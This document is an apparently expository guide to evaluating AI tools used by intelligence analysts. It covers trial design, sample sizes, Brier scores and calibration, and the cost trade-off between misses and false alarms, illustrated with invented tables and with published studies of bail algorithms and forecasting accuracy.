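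Evaluators need to oversample rare kinds of question. If 4% of an agency's questions involve deception, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 8. Evaluators can instead sort questions by kind and draw enough of each. One kind should be unanswerable questions, for which the right response is that the evidence can't settle the matter.

The results then have to be weighted back to the real mix, by multiplying the score for each kind by its share of the agency's work and adding up the products. In this invented example, the test has 100 ordinary, 50 deceptive and 50 unanswerable questions:

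| Kind of question | Share of test | Share of real work | Team right | AI alone right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Deceptive | 25% | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| Unanswerable | 25% | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| **Average in the test** | | | **72.5%** | **55.0%** |
| **Weighted to real work** | | | **86.6%** | **86.9%** |

The team is far ahead of the AI in the test but very slightly behind on the real mix of questions. The second result depends heavily on the assumption that 4% of real questions are deceptive, and nobody knows the true share because the most successful deceptions go unnoticed. If the share were 5%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary questions, the team and the AI would score about the same. At 10%, the team would lead by 84.2% to 82.4%. The evaluator should therefore report the score for each kind of question and show how the total changes across plausible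 shares.

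## Designing the experiment

Suppose an agency installs an AI tool and lets its analysts choose whether to use it. After three months, the analysts who use it are right on 85% of test questions and the others on 80%. The tool may have caused the difference, but perhaps the best analysts took it up first and would have scored 85% anyway. Randomly assigning analysts to work with or without the AI deals with this problem, because skill and enthusiasm will then be about equal in both groups, apart from chance differences that statistics can allow for.

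Only the human-alone and team conditions need random assignment. The evaluator can run the AI by itself on every case.

### Randomising cases, analysts or offices

If the evaluator randomises cases, each analyst answers some questions with the AI and others without it. The analyst's general ability then affects both scores equally, so the trial needs fewer people. But she may learn something from the AI on one question, such as that lorries always gather at the border crossing at harvest time, and use it on a later question that she answers without the AI.

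If the evaluator randomises analysts, each one works either with or without the AI for the whole trial, and those who have it get time to develop habits with it. But analysts can pass on what the AI found to colleagues who don't have it, which shrinks the measured gain. Suppose the AI raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, and analysts without it get its full benefit on a fifth of their questions through colleagues. They will score 81%, so the measured gain will be four points instead of five. To detect that smaller gain, the evaluator needs about 50% more judgements.

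Randomising whole offices prevents most of this contamination, but it takes far more people. With four offices in each group, one excellent manager could skew the result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises choosing the unit of randomisation according to how the AI's effects spread between people. For self-contained questions that take an hour, that will usually mean randomising cases. A trial of a drafting assistant that changes how people work over several months should randomise analysts, or offices if colleagues write reports together.

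For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend first sorting participants by expertise and familiarity with AI, then randomising within each level. Otherwise, most of the experienced analysts could end up in one group by chance. The main analysis should also keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. If 40 of 100 analysts given the tool never open it, leaving them out would undo the randomisation, because the remaining 60 chose to use it.

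### Separate groups or a crossover

In a trial with parallel groups, each analyst works either with the AI or without it, while in a crossover trial each analyst does both. Half the analysts might use the AI in the first week and work without it in the second, while the other half do the reverse. The two orders are necessary because people improve with practice. If everyone used the AI in the second week, the measured effect of the AI would include that improvement.

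Reversing the order does not remove *carry-over*, which is any effect of the first condition that lasts into the second. Suppose analysts score 80% without the AI and 85% with it, but those who start with the AI pick up a useful checklist from it and score 83% after losing it. Their apparent gain from the AI is two points, while the analysts who started without it gain five. The average is 3.5 points, which is lower than the true gain of five. If those who started with the AI had instead got out of the habit of opening the original reports and fallen to 77%, the average would have been 6.5 points, which is too high.

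A break between the two periods helps people forget particular cases, which is why Agarwal and colleagues had their radiologists wait at least two weeks, but it will not make people forget a checklist. The evaluator can look for carry-over by comparing the gains in the two groups, although this comparison will often fail to detect it in a small trial. If carry-over seems likely, the evaluator can analyze only the first period, as an ordinary parallel-group trial with half the data.

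Analysts should also get different questions in the two periods, because they may remember the answers. The evaluator can prepare two sets of questions and randomly choose which set each analyst answers with the AI.

### Advice at the start or after a first judgement

The evaluator can show the AI's advice at the start or ask the analyst for her own judgement first. Asking first lets the evaluator see how the advice changed her judgement. If the analyst writes 70%, sees the AI's 30% and ends at 35%, the evaluator knows that she moved most of the way towards the AI. If she sees the advice at the start and writes 35%, she might have given the same answer without it.

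Analysts' first judgements are a poor substitute for a human-alone group, because asking for a first judgement changes how people work. Analysts have to read the file before they see the AI's answer, and may then defend their own. They may also rush the first judgement because they know help is coming. Suppose a human-alone group scores 75%, while analysts who expect advice score 70% on their first judgements and 82% on their final ones. The gain from first to final judgement is 12 points, but augmentation, measured against the human-alone group, is only 7.

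*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimonies, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the assessment was wrong, people who judged first were closer to what the testimonies indicated. When it was right, people who saw it first seemed to do better in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample. For people who judged first, these comparisons use the judgements they made before seeing the assessment, so the results show that wrong advice misleads people, but not that judging first improves the final decision.

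An evaluator can measure the effect of asking analysts for a first judgement by comparing three groups: no AI, AI from the start, and AI after a first judgement. If the trial has only two groups, the group with AI should follow the procedure the agency intends to use. If analysts will have the chatbot open all day, a test that makes them write down an answer first may make the tool look safer than it is.

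### Real or simulated errors

A good AI makes few mistakes, so a trial may reveal little about how analysts handle them. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an analyst who answers 20 questions will see about two wrong answers from it. The evaluator could instead write false advice, choosing the number and kind of errors. They could then give two groups the same case, one with correct advice and one with false advice, and measure how much damage the false advice does.

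Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A person inventing a mistake might change a date, while a language model might merge two people with similar names. The frequency of errors also matters, because analysts who see the AI fail on half their questions will soon stop trusting it and will no longer behave like analysts whose AI fails once a week.

A compromise is to run the real AI on several hundred cases, save its answers, and include somewhat more of the wrong ones than a random sample would contain. The errors are then real, though still more frequent than in normal use. Saved answers don't work for a chatbot, because its answers depend on what the analyst asks. The evaluator needs the live system in that case, and could plant a misleading report in the case file instead. Participants should agree beforehand to a study that may contain false advice, and the evaluator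 should tell them afterwards which advice was false. Otherwise they may use an invented fact in their real work.

### A trial with judges

A criminal justice trial randomised cases in real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that scores people on their age and nine facts about their criminal history. A fixed formula then recommends a signature bond or cash bail. A computer calculated the score in every case, and the trial randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw it. The judge made every decision, with or without the score.

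The researchers counted a signature bond as correct if the person would not be arrested for a new crime after getting one, and cash bail as correct if the person would be. This runs into the problem of selective labels, because nobody knows what the people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment gets round it when the judge with advice is compared with the judge without. Here are some invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 cases:

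| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (wrong) | 200 | 180 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (right) | 550 | 560 |
| Cash bail (unknown) | 250 | 260 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge demanded unnecessary bail from *N* − 550 of them without advice and *N* − 560 with it. *N* is unknown, but it cancels out when the two figures are compared, leaving 10 fewer unnecessary demands for bail with advice. There were also 20 fewer wrong releases, so the advice prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases. The evaluator can therefore measure augmentation without knowing how accurate the judge is in either condition.

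The algorithm alone is harder to compare, because it never decided a case. In the real cases that the researchers analysed, the judge decided 943 without advice. The algorithm would have demanded cash bail in 195 cases where the judge chose a signature bond, and the outcomes of those cases are known. It would have chosen a signature bond in 89 cases where the judge demanded bail, and nobody knows what those people would have done under a signature bond. If all 89 would have been arrested again, the algorithm would have made 89 more errors than the judge on those cases. If none would, it would have made 89 fewer. The difference between their error counts is therefore uncertain by 178 out of 943 cases, or 19 percentage points. D'Amour explains that combining both groups of the trial narrows this range, because the judge released somewhat different people with and without advice.

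The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Chance decides which cases come with advice. (In records from outside a trial, the recorded facts about each case must account for who got advice.)
2. Every case could have ended up in either group.
3. The advice affects what happens only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told people their scores and they behaved differently as a result.
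4. Advice in one case does not affect decisions in another. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

The fourth assumption could still fail if a judge who has seen hundreds of scores starts to weigh factors as the algorithm does, even in cases where no score is shown. The experiment would then understate the influence of the advice. In intelligence, the third assumption would fail if a minister took a report less seriously because it was labelled "AI-assisted".

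The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without advice and 75.5% with it, but accuracy did not detectably improve. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues also found no detectable improvement when they counted missed court dates or violent crimes instead of all new crimes.

The algorithm alone was harsher than the judge and demanded unnecessary bail more often, with no clear difference in wrong releases. Which was better depends on how bad each error is. If one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one wrong release, the data favour the judge. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better, and they did not favour the algorithm at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also gave the facts of each case to Llama 3, a language model, and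 it too was harsher than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method, because they had data for only about 40% of the trial's cases. Results for a points formula and Llama 3 also don't show how well a current model would do. The design is easier to transfer than the results. An agency could randomly choose which incoming leads arrive with an AI's recommendation, while officers still decide which leads to follow up.

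### How many analysts a trial needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to tell 80% accuracy from 85%. By convention, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of independent judgements in each group is then:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level and 0.84 to the conventional 80% power. With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900.

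Judgements by the same analyst are correlated, since a good analyst tends to be right repeatedly. If each analyst makes *m* judgements with correlation *ρ*, the evaluator must multiply the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. For 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs about 2,600 judgements from about 130 analysts.

Asking each analyst more questions helps less than one might expect. With 100 questions each, a group still needs about 98 analysts, and no number of questions brings it below about 90. The choice of what to randomise makes a much bigger difference:

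| What chance assigns | Judgements per analyst | Analysts needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 with the AI, 10 without | About 80 |
| Analysts | 20 in one condition | About 260 |
| Offices of 15 analysts | 20 in one condition | About 780 |

The first row assumes that there is no carry-over and that the AI helps everyone equally. If its benefit varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number rises to about 110. The last row assumes a correlation of just 0.02 between judgements by different people in the same office.

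The questions are a sample, just as the analysts are. If all 260 analysts answer the same 20 questions, the result may depend on one question that the AI happened to get wrong. It is better to draw each analyst's 20 questions from a bank of several hundred.

These numbers are large by the standards of existing research. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how language models affect human performance. The median study had 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two groups and had each person make 20 judgements would have only about a 44% chance of detecting a gain from 80% to 85%. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the tool made no difference.

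*Principles and Guidelines* would limit the false-alarm risk to 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the number of analysts needed per group from 130 to about 220. The stricter threshold makes sense for a published claim that others will rely on, but an agency choosing between two licences may accept more risk of a false alarm, especially if it can cancel the contract.

### What a small agency can do

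Many agencies and units don't have 80 analysts to spare, let alone 260. They could look only for large gains. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes about 29 analysts per group, with the same 20 judgements each. A smaller trial could show that a tool is very good, but it could not rule out a useful gain of five points.

Crossovers and other paired designs compare each analyst with herself, which makes better use of the analysts available. Agencies can also share the work of preparing cases. Paskov and colleagues list standardised task libraries among the solutions their interviewees proposed. A shared library could hold unclassified or invented cases with agreed answers, provided that nobody posts them where a model might be trained on them.

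Agencies with the same tool could also pool their trials. Six agencies with 14 analysts each would have 84 analysts, enough for the first row of the table. Each agency should randomise cases among its own staff, so that differences between agencies aren't mistaken for the effect of the AI. If the agencies use the same scoring rules and model version, they need to share only the results, not the secret files.

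*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol with volunteers, concluded instead that seeking statistical power "does not make sense" for such studies and that describing in detail how people use the AI is more useful. Watching ten analysts closely could reveal that they never open the cited sources, which an accuracy score would not show. But it cannot establish whether they are right 80% or 85% of the time. A small agency might reasonably start with observation, fix the problems it finds, and save its analysts' time for a pooled trial.

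### Making the test resemble the work

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered only in the field that features of the clinics and their surroundings stopped it from working properly. The report recommends studying how people do the job before designing the test, and making sure the test includes unusual situations that may be beyond the AI's limits.

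Participants in a test of an intelligence tool should be trained analysts who know the subject, because students may have less to add to the AI's answer and more reason to defer to it. The time limit should match the job, since an analyst with two hours can open every source the AI cites, while one with ten minutes must choose which to open. An agency that does both urgent and longer analyses should test both time limits.

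Analysts without the AI should keep their usual tools. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off in one, which isolates the effect of the AI. But if the agency is replacing an old search tool with a new one that includes AI, it would want to compare the whole new tool with the old one. It could add a third group that uses the new interface without AI to find out which part helps. The evaluator should also check logs for unauthorised AI use, because if analysts in the human-alone group consult a chatbot, their results won't show how they perform without AI.

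If reviewers normally check reports before they go out, the evaluator can score each report before and after review to see how many errors the reviewers catch.

Analysts need practice with the tool before the scored questions begin, or the trial will partly measure how quickly they learn to use it. Feedback should also match what they get on the job, since the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback may affect synergy. Analysts who normally learn within weeks whether they were right should get the answers to their practice questions, but those who normally wait ten years should not.

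Besides the outcomes, the written plan should cover the number of analysts, the reasons for excluding anyone and how the results will be analyzed. The evaluator should also preregister the plan, which means filing a dated copy before the trial starts. A secret trial can't use a public registry, but an inspector general or another agency could hold the copy.

### When the model changes

The trial of the bail algorithm randomly assigned cases from mid-2017 to 2019, according to slides from a talk about it (Imai, 2025), and the paper appeared in September 2025. The delay didn't matter much because the algorithm was a fixed formula, but a language model from 2019 would have been obsolete long before the paper appeared.

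Paskov and colleagues warn that a provider may also update the model, its safety filters or other settings during a trial. This is especially a problem in a crossover, because if the update comes between the two periods, half the analysts will have used the old model and half the new one. The evaluator then can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the order. The agency should ask the provider to keep one version available until the trial ends. It should also record the exact version, the dates, the standing instructions given to the model, and the databases and search tools it could use.

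IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* describes a growing concern among charities and development organisations that randomised trials are too slow for AI, and argues against abandoning them. An agency that has already run a trial with an older model can reduce the delay by reusing that trial's cases. Suppose the new model gives the same answers as the old one on 85 of 100 cases. The agency can start with a small trial on the other 15, where the old results are least likely to apply. It should also include some of the 85, because analysts who have heard that the new model is better may check it less even when its answer is the same. This approach works better for tools that give one answer per case than for chatbots, whose answers depend on the conversation.

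An agency can also run a trial each time it introduces a new version. If 12 teams are due to receive the version over three months, the agency can randomly choose which four get it each month. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, and the rollout takes no longer than planned. Twelve teams are too few to detect a gain of five points, but the agency can combine results from several updates to learn whether new versions usually help.

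## Scoring the judgements

After a trial of border questions, the evaluator has the probabilities people gave and a record of what then happened. The simplest way to score the forecasts is to count one as right if it was above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it didn't. But this gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score, although a minister who reads 99% has far less reason to prepare for the event not happening.

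The *Brier score*, which averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0), preserves that difference. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Here is an invented example with five events:

| Event | Outcome | Analyst alone | Squared error | Team | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
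| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.144** | | **0.1825** |

Both are right four times in five, but the team has the worse Brier score because it was confident in its one error. An AI that made analysts more confident but no more accurate would produce this pattern, and counting right answers would not reveal it.

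Bold forecasts score better than cautious ones if the forecaster is right often enough. If the team and the analyst each kept using their current probabilities for right and wrong calls, the team would overtake the analyst once each was right more than 86% of the time. Five events are also far too few to judge anyone. If the fifth event had happened, the team would have scored 0.0025 and the analyst 0.104.

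### Scores that reward an honest probability

Participants in a trial know they will be scored, so the scoring rule shouldn't give them a reason to misstate what they think. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

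Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose an analyst believes that the border has a 70% chance of closing, and her score is the plain gap between her forecast and the outcome, without squaring. If she says 70%, she expects a gap of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If she says 100%, she expects only 0.30, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score she expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. In general, if she believes *p* and says *q*:

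**Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²**

The analyst can't change the first term by changing the probability she reports, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. Counting right answers is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because an analyst who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same score whether she reports 51% or 100%.

In the 1970s, researchers turned such rules into a systematic way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also strictly proper but penalises confident errors more heavily. In the five-event example, the team's Brier score is 27% worse than the analyst's, and its logarithmic score is 37% worse.

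The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong. Partly for this reason, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) preferred the Brier score in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, where 19% of the forecasts they studied were either 0% or 100%. An agency that fears false certainty most might reasonably report both scores, as long as it specifies the main one in its plan in advance.

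### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have poor Brier scores for different reasons. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that splits the score into these parts:

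**Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error**

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that didn't, and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. To calculate the other two terms, the evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds how often the events in each group happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and its stated probability.

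In an invented example, three forecasters answer 100 questions about whether events will happen, and 50 of the events do. The second and third forecasters judge the same 50 events likely. Of those, 40 happen, and 10 of the other 50 also happen.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
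| Says 95% or 5% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. The third discriminates as well as the second and only needs to give less extreme probabilities. If an AI tool moves analysts from the third row to the second, an agency might get the same gain from a training course. Discrimination is much harder to improve without better information or reasoning.

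Another common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't happen, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the five-event example, the analyst scores 1 because she gave the false alarm a lower probability (0.6) than either real event (0.7). The team gave all three events 0.95, so it scores 0.83.

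### Putting a number on "likely"

Analysts often express probabilities in words instead of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds.

Official scales are meant to prevent such misunderstandings. The American one comes from ODNI's directive on analytic standards, and Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, reproduce NATO's:

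| American term | Probability | NATO term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Highly unlikely | Under 10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Even chance | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 60–90% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Highly likely | Over 90% |

Evaluators usually score a probability word by replacing it with the midpoint of its range. "Likely" becomes 67.5% on the American scale and 75% on NATO's. So an American analyst could write "likely" to mean 57%, and a NATO colleague could read it as 75%. Dhami (2018) warns that such misreadings can compound when one agency builds on another's reports.

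Friedman and colleagues measured how much rounding reduces accuracy. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions in a geopolitical tournament, and rounded each one to the midpoint of the official term whose range included it. With the current American scale, Brier scores got worse by 0.7% on average, and by 6.1% for "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's participants. Rounding to three levels, as if "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence were probabilities, made the average score 11.8% worse. Rounding to two, as when a report says only "we judge that", made it 31.4% worse.

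Confidence levels aren't meant to express probability. ODNI's directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. But Friedman and colleagues point to a 2017 American assessment of Russian election interference whose key judgements gave confidence levels but none of the official likelihood terms. An evaluator can't calculate a Brier score for a judgement made with "high confidence" without guessing what probability the analyst had in mind.

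Readers' misinterpretation of probability words loses more information than the rounding does. Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans an invented intelligence forecast and asked what probability the analyst meant. Among participants who had seen NATO's full scale, 40% of those given just the word chose a number inside its official range, compared with 69% of those given the numerical range. Adding the word to the range made no difference. The participants came from an online panel, and people who read intelligence for a living probably do better. In a CIA survey, analysts and policy officials both most often put "good chance" at 70%, but for "highly likely" the analysts most often said 90% and the officials 80%.

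When old reports express likelihoods only in words, evaluators can ask readers to infer the probabilities. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, by Lehner and colleagues, applies this method to fourteen documents on complex political subjects. However, the resulting scores may partly measure the readers' own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on a comparison between American intelligence reports and a prediction market, notes that the probabilities readers inferred from the reports correlated strongly with their personal forecasts.

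In a trial of an AI tool, the simplest approach is to have everyone give a numerical probability. If the AI gives 92% and analysts write "very likely", which the evaluator converts to 87.5%, some of the difference in their scores will come from the conversion.

### How accurate analysts were without AI

Mandel and Barnes's study of real intelligence forecasts is the most useful one. They examined reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011 in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves senior officials across the government. The division gave its forecasts probabilities in internal versions of the reports, using nine values from 0/10 to 10/10, but left the numbers out of the finished versions.

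The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest were explanations of events or forecasts that depended on something else happening. Analysts had given numbers for 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts, and 1,562 of those had clear outcomes. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514. Two experts from outside the division decided what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

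The Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Uncertainty was 0.240, discrimination 0.182 and calibration error 0.016. The area under the ROC curve was 0.940, with senior analysts at 0.951 and junior ones at 0.909. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on important ones, perhaps because managers and ministers challenge those forecasts most.

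Leaving out vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes recalculated the score with those forecasts included. When they added the ambiguous outcomes with partial marks, the score rose to 0.090. When they instead added the forecasts without numbers, counting each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still far below the 0.24 that someone would get by always stating the overall frequency.

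The same group later reached similar results. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and warned that accuracy falls substantially if readers interpret the verbal terms in their own way.

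These forecasts predate AI chatbots, so they are a baseline for analysts without them, but an agency can't just compare its own team's score with 0.074. In the data of Friedman and colleagues, the tournament's forecasters averaged 0.153, and even the superforecasters averaged 0.093. That doesn't prove the Canadian analysts were better, because they chose which forecasts to make, while the tournament set its questions. The Canadian forecasts had also passed through managers and often colleagues, so they were closer to an office's work than to one person's. A fair test of a team still needs analysts without AI to answer the same questions.

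The study also suggests a cheap rival to the AI. Mandel and Barnes corrected the underconfidence with a formula that pushes every probability away from 50%:

**New probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)**

*f* is the original probability, and *a* sets how strongly the formula pushes it toward 0 or 1. The best value of *a* was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and cut calibration error from 0.016 to 0.0018. Since the formula doesn't change the order of the forecasts, discrimination stays the same and the Brier score would fall to about 0.060. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Mandel and Barnes chose *a* using the same forecasts, and they advise other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts. But an agency could fit such a formula to its analysts' past forecasts and apply it to new ones. If an AI-assisted team beats the analysts' raw probabilities but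 not the corrected ones, the agency may not need the AI to improve its forecasts.

### Misses and false alarms

The Brier score gives the same penalty to a 5% forecast for an attack that happens and a 95% forecast for one that doesn't, but few officials would see these errors as equally bad. An evaluator should therefore also report the *miss rate* (the share of real events without a warning, or one minus recall) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of non-events with a warning).

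Suppose the trial has 200 questions, and the border really closes in 20 of them:

| | Analysts alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| False alarms | 18 of 180 (10%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| All errors | 22 | 38 |

The team makes more errors than the analysts alone but misses fewer closures. A *cost-weighted score* determines which is better by multiplying the number of errors of each kind by the cost of one such error and adding the results. In the earlier example of the diplomats, an unnecessary evacuation costs 2 million, and a missed closure costs 8 million more than evacuating would have. The analysts' errors then cost 68 million and the team's 88 million, so the agency would do better without the AI.

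Ish and colleagues think that weighing the cost of false alarms against the cost of misses works well for a business. A company that uses software to place advertisements, for example, knows the price of each advertisement and the profit on each sale. They doubt that the method works in intelligence. When a missile warning system gives a false alarm, the base loses some hours of normal operations, and when it misses an attack, people die. They write that these losses are "not even in the same units". For tools that choose what analysts read, they would instead report how many misses to expect for a given amount of analysts' time.

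An evaluator can respect this objection and still help the official choose. The team in the table avoids two misses but raises 18 more false alarms, or nine for each miss avoided. It is the better choice only if the official thinks a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The official can then decide whether nine needless evacuations are worse than one embassy caught unprepared, instead of accepting the evaluator's weight. Ben-Michael and colleagues presented their bail results this way, giving the ratio at which the judge did better.

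The AI may also have changed nothing except how readily analysts issue warnings. If analysts alone had warned at a probability of 30% instead of 50%, they might have had the same 10% miss rate and 20% false-alarm rate as the team. With the analysts' probabilities, the evaluator can check this by lowering their warning threshold until their false-alarm rate matches the team's, then comparing the miss rates.

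### Speed and severe errors

Some analysts object to accuracy scores altogether. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the American government, quotes one who argues that a warning which waits for confidence comes too late for policymakers to prepare. The objection is fair to a single score taken at the end, but evaluators can score the same question at several dates. An invented set of results might look like this:

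| Measure | Analysts alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score 30 days before the deadline | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Brier score 7 days before the deadline | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Median time per judgement | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Time exceeded by the slowest tenth | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Severe errors in 200 judgements | 1 | 4 |

The team is more accurate early on, when a minister can still act, but no more accurate in the last week. It is usually quicker, but its slowest cases take longer, perhaps because analysts have to correct a wrong answer. A single index would need a weight for each minute and each severe error, and whoever chose those weights would largely decide whether the team scored better.

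Severe errors need their own row because they barely change an average Brier score. One false alarm at 95% probability adds less than 0.005 to the average of 200 forecasts. But severe errors are so few that chance can easily produce a difference between the team and the analysts. If both were equally prone to them, there would still be a 37.5% chance of five such errors splitting four to one or five to zero. The evaluator should therefore describe each error and trace whether the AI contributed to it.

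### How large a difference matters

A Brier difference of 0.03 means little to most managers, but they can translate it into a number of right answers. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every answer with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time and score 0.16. At 85% confidence she would score 0.1275, and at 90% she would score 0.09. Around that level, a fall of 0.03 is worth roughly five more right answers per hundred. If the agency's plan sets a target of five more, the agency can express that target as a fall of 0.03 in the Brier score.

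The evaluator then has to show how precisely the trial measured the difference. Each question should usually count as one observation, because forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together. Friedman and colleagues treated their 888,328 forecasts as 380 observations for this reason. Suppose a trial has 200 separate questions, and the gap between the analysts' and the team's squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The average gap then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.028.

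With that margin, the true improvement at 30 days, which the table shows as 0.20 to 0.16, could be from about 0.01 to 0.07. The team is very probably better, but the gain could be smaller than the 0.03 the agency asked for. At 7 days the measured difference is zero, and the same margin makes a gain of 0.03 unlikely. Narrowing the margin to 0.015 would take almost 700 questions.

A real gain can also make no practical difference if it never moves a forecast across the probability at which the minister would act (20% in the diplomats example). An evaluator who knows that threshold can count how many forecasts crossed it in the right direction and how many in the wrong one.

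## Measuring how analysts use the AI's advice

A team can do worse than its own AI because analysts reject good advice, because they accept bad advice, or both. Analysts who reject good advice may need to see the AI's track record, while those who accept bad advice may need more time to check it. An agency can't tell from a Brier score which problem it has. To find out, the evaluator needs the analyst's first judgement, the AI's advice, the analyst's final judgement and the truth for every case.

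Here is an invented record of 200 yes-or-no questions. It assumes that analysts never change their answer when the AI agrees with them.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **153** |

The analysts' first judgements, used here as a proxy for the human-alone score, were right 65% of the time (130 of 200). The AI was right 80% of the time and the team 76.5%. A team that always chose the right answer when either the analyst or the AI had it would have scored 90%.

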